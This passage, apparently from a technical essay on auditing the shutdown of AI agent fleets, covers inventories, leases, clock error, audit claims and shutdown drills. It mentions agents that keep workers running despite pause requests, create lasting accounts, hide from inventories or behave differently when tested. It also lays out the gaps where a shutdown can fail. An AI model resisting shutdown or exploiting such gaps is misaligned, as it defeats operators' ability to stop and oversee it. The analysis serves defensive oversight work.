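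Uncertainty about membership can prevent common knowledge even in a group of one. Suppose agent 1 is the only agent running and knows about the stop order. If the group is defined by the list "agent 1", the order is common knowledge, because for a single agent common knowledge is the same as knowledge. But if agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2 is also running and has not received the order, then agent 1 does not know that every running agent knows about the order, so the order is not common knowledge among "the running agents". *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (2021) gives a similar example about a group of internet trolls with only one member.

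For an auditor, "all listed agents have stopped" and "all agents running on our account have stopped" are different claims, even if they cover the same agents. Evidence for the second claim must also show that the list is complete. One way to show this is to block the creation of new agents, wait for requests already under way to end, and then compare lists from several sources, such as the host machines and the model service.

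An auditor can also use two lists to estimate how many agents are missing from both. Suppose the hosts list 9,900 agents, the model service lists 9,800, and 9,702 appear on both lists. The hosts' list then contains 99% of the model service's agents. If it contains the same share of the whole fleet, the fleet has 9,900 / 0.99 = 10,000 agents. Together the two lists contain 9,998, so about two are missing. The estimate assumes that the lists miss agents independently. An agent trying to hide would probably avoid both, so the true number could be higher.

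A list of running agents would not include the lasting user account that one agent created on the package service during the OpenAI incident. Many research workloads also shared one credential for the service, so a record of the credential's use could not by itself identify the agent responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a message in which one agent complained that another still had many workers running on Hugging Face's servers and had ignored requests to pause them. Stopping every agent on OpenAI's machines would not necessarily have stopped those workers.

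*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems governed by one organisation from those that span several. A company that runs every agent in a system can reach them all, but when its agents work with those of other organisations, no participant can reach every agent. A bank in such a system can truthfully say that its own agents have stopped, but not that the whole system has.

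An operator can sometimes do without an inventory by making a claim about an enforcement point. If every payment must go through one service, the service's log can show that it accepted no payment after a certain time. The log covers both listed and unlisted agents, but it doesn't show what else they may be doing.

### What different audit claims require

The table compares seven claims that an operator might make after a shutdown. T is a stated time, ε is the length of a time window, and d is the largest possible difference between any two clocks.

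| Claim | Guarantee needed | Main assumptions | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents stopped simultaneously | Simultaneous stop | Perfect shared clocks, limited delays, complete inventory | None that is conclusive, because equal clock readings can still be d apart | Two recorded stops more than d apart, or one agent still running |
| All agents stopped within ε of one another | Joint stop within ε | Every order arrives within a known time, complete inventory | Recorded stops at most ε − d apart | Recorded stops more than ε + d apart, or one agent still running |
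| All agents had stopped by T | Deadline stop | Leases bind every agent, actions have a maximum length, complete inventory | Time of the last lease, clock records, tests of the lease checks | An agent's action recorded after T + d |
| All agents received the stop order | Delivery of the order | Agents cannot forge one another's signatures, complete inventory | A signed acknowledgement from each agent | An agent that never received the order |
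| All work has ended for good | Termination that lasts | No timers, queues or restarts can revive work, complete inventory | A snapshot, or the final signal in Dijkstra and Scholten's method | A job that runs later without a new instruction |
| The payment service accepted no payment after T | Enforcement at one point | Every payment uses the service, and its log is complete | The service's log, compared with the bank's accounts | A payment accepted after T |
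| Every listed agent's last permitted action was logged before T, with clock error at most d | Enforcement and logging of every action | No listed agent can still obtain permission, and the log is complete | The inventory, expired leases, the log and clock records | A later permitted action, one missing from the log, or a clock error above d |

A missing acknowledgement leaves the claim that every agent received the order unproved but does not refute it, because the network may have lost the reply. An unlisted agent that keeps running refutes the claims that all agents stopped, but not the last claim, which is much weaker. An auditor can check each part of that last claim.

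By the second row, recorded stop times cannot confirm the guarantee for the example fleet. On the lossless network, idle agents that stop on receipt all stop within 40 milliseconds of one another, but their clocks may be 50 milliseconds apart, so ε − d is negative. A proof from the network's delivery times can still support the guarantee. If the clocks agreed to within 1 millisecond, recorded stops up to 39 milliseconds apart would confirm it directly.

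### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the example fleet makes payments through one payment service and uses 30-second leases. After a shutdown over the network that loses 1% of messages, the operator writes: "At 14:00 we shut down all our agents simultaneously. Every agent confirmed the order, and nothing is still running." A version that the evidence could support might read:

> At 13:58 we blocked the creation of new agents. Our inventory then listed 10,000 agents. At 14:00:00 the controller sent the stop order and issued its last leases, which expired at 14:00:30. By 14:01, host machines had reported that the processes of 9,998 listed agents had ended. We cannot reach the other two machines and do not know whether the agents on them are running. The payment service checks the lease on every request. It recorded the last payment by a listed agent as complete at 14:00:31.4, and has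 accepted none from any agent since. The clocks of the controller, the hosts and the payment service agreed to within 50 milliseconds throughout. This statement does not cover agents missing from the inventory, programs that agents may have started on other companies' machines, or payments that the service had already passed to other banks.

The new version drops the word "simultaneously" because some agents missed the order and kept working until their leases expired. It also replaces the agents' confirmations with reports from their hosts. It lists the two unreachable machines separately because the operator knows that their agents can't make any more payments, but doesn't know whether they have stopped.

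The revised statement is also easier to disprove because, unlike the original, it includes times and a list that an auditor can check. A payment in the bank's accounts that is missing from the service's log would show that the log is incomplete or that agents have another way to pay. A clock that was two minutes slow would cast doubt on the times.

### What drills can show

Operators can also test a shutdown by practising it. Suppose a fleet passes 60 drills, where passing means that every listed agent stops by the deadline. Let p be the probability that a drill fails. If the drills are independent and p is the same each time, the chance of passing all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

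p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

An operator that runs 60 shutdown drills without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. For n drills without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such drills. If one of the 60 drills fails, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The agents in a drill share a controller and a network, and a fault in either could leave thousands of them running at once. Their stops therefore can't be counted as independent trials. If they could, sixty successful drills with 10,000 agents each would give 600,000 stops and put the failure rate for a single agent below one in 200,000.

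The result also applies only to conditions like those in the drills. If a data centre's connection is down one time in 1,000, 60 drills have about a 6% chance of including an outage. Drills at quiet times do not show what happens when agents are flooding the network. Lu also warns that a capable agent may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

A fleet can take longer to stop than the longest delay seen in drills. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which 16 agents held 10-second leases. In a staged attack, all of them paused after 7.8 to 7.9 seconds, when their leases ran out, so the leases were evidently about 2 seconds old at the start. Agents with freshly renewed leases could have continued for the full 10 seconds, so an operator who took 7.9 seconds as the maximum would have set the deadline too early.

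Even if conditions never change, a later drill will probably exceed the longest delay recorded so far. Suppose the delays in all drills are independent, follow the same distribution and never tie. After 60 drills, the next has a one in 61 chance of setting a new record, because the longest of the 61 delays is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that at least one of the next 60 drills will break the record is one half. The operator can still say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of shutdowns under the same conditions will finish within the longest delay seen in the first 60 drills.

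An upper limit has to come from the design, as in the formula for leases, and drills are most useful for testing the assumptions behind that limit. To test them, an operator can disconnect a data centre, restart a crashed machine with a saved task, or set an agent's clock back by a minute. If the payment service still accepts requests from the agent with the slow clock after its lease has expired, the service is not checking leases against its own clock. Sixty routine drills with accurate clocks could easily miss this fault.
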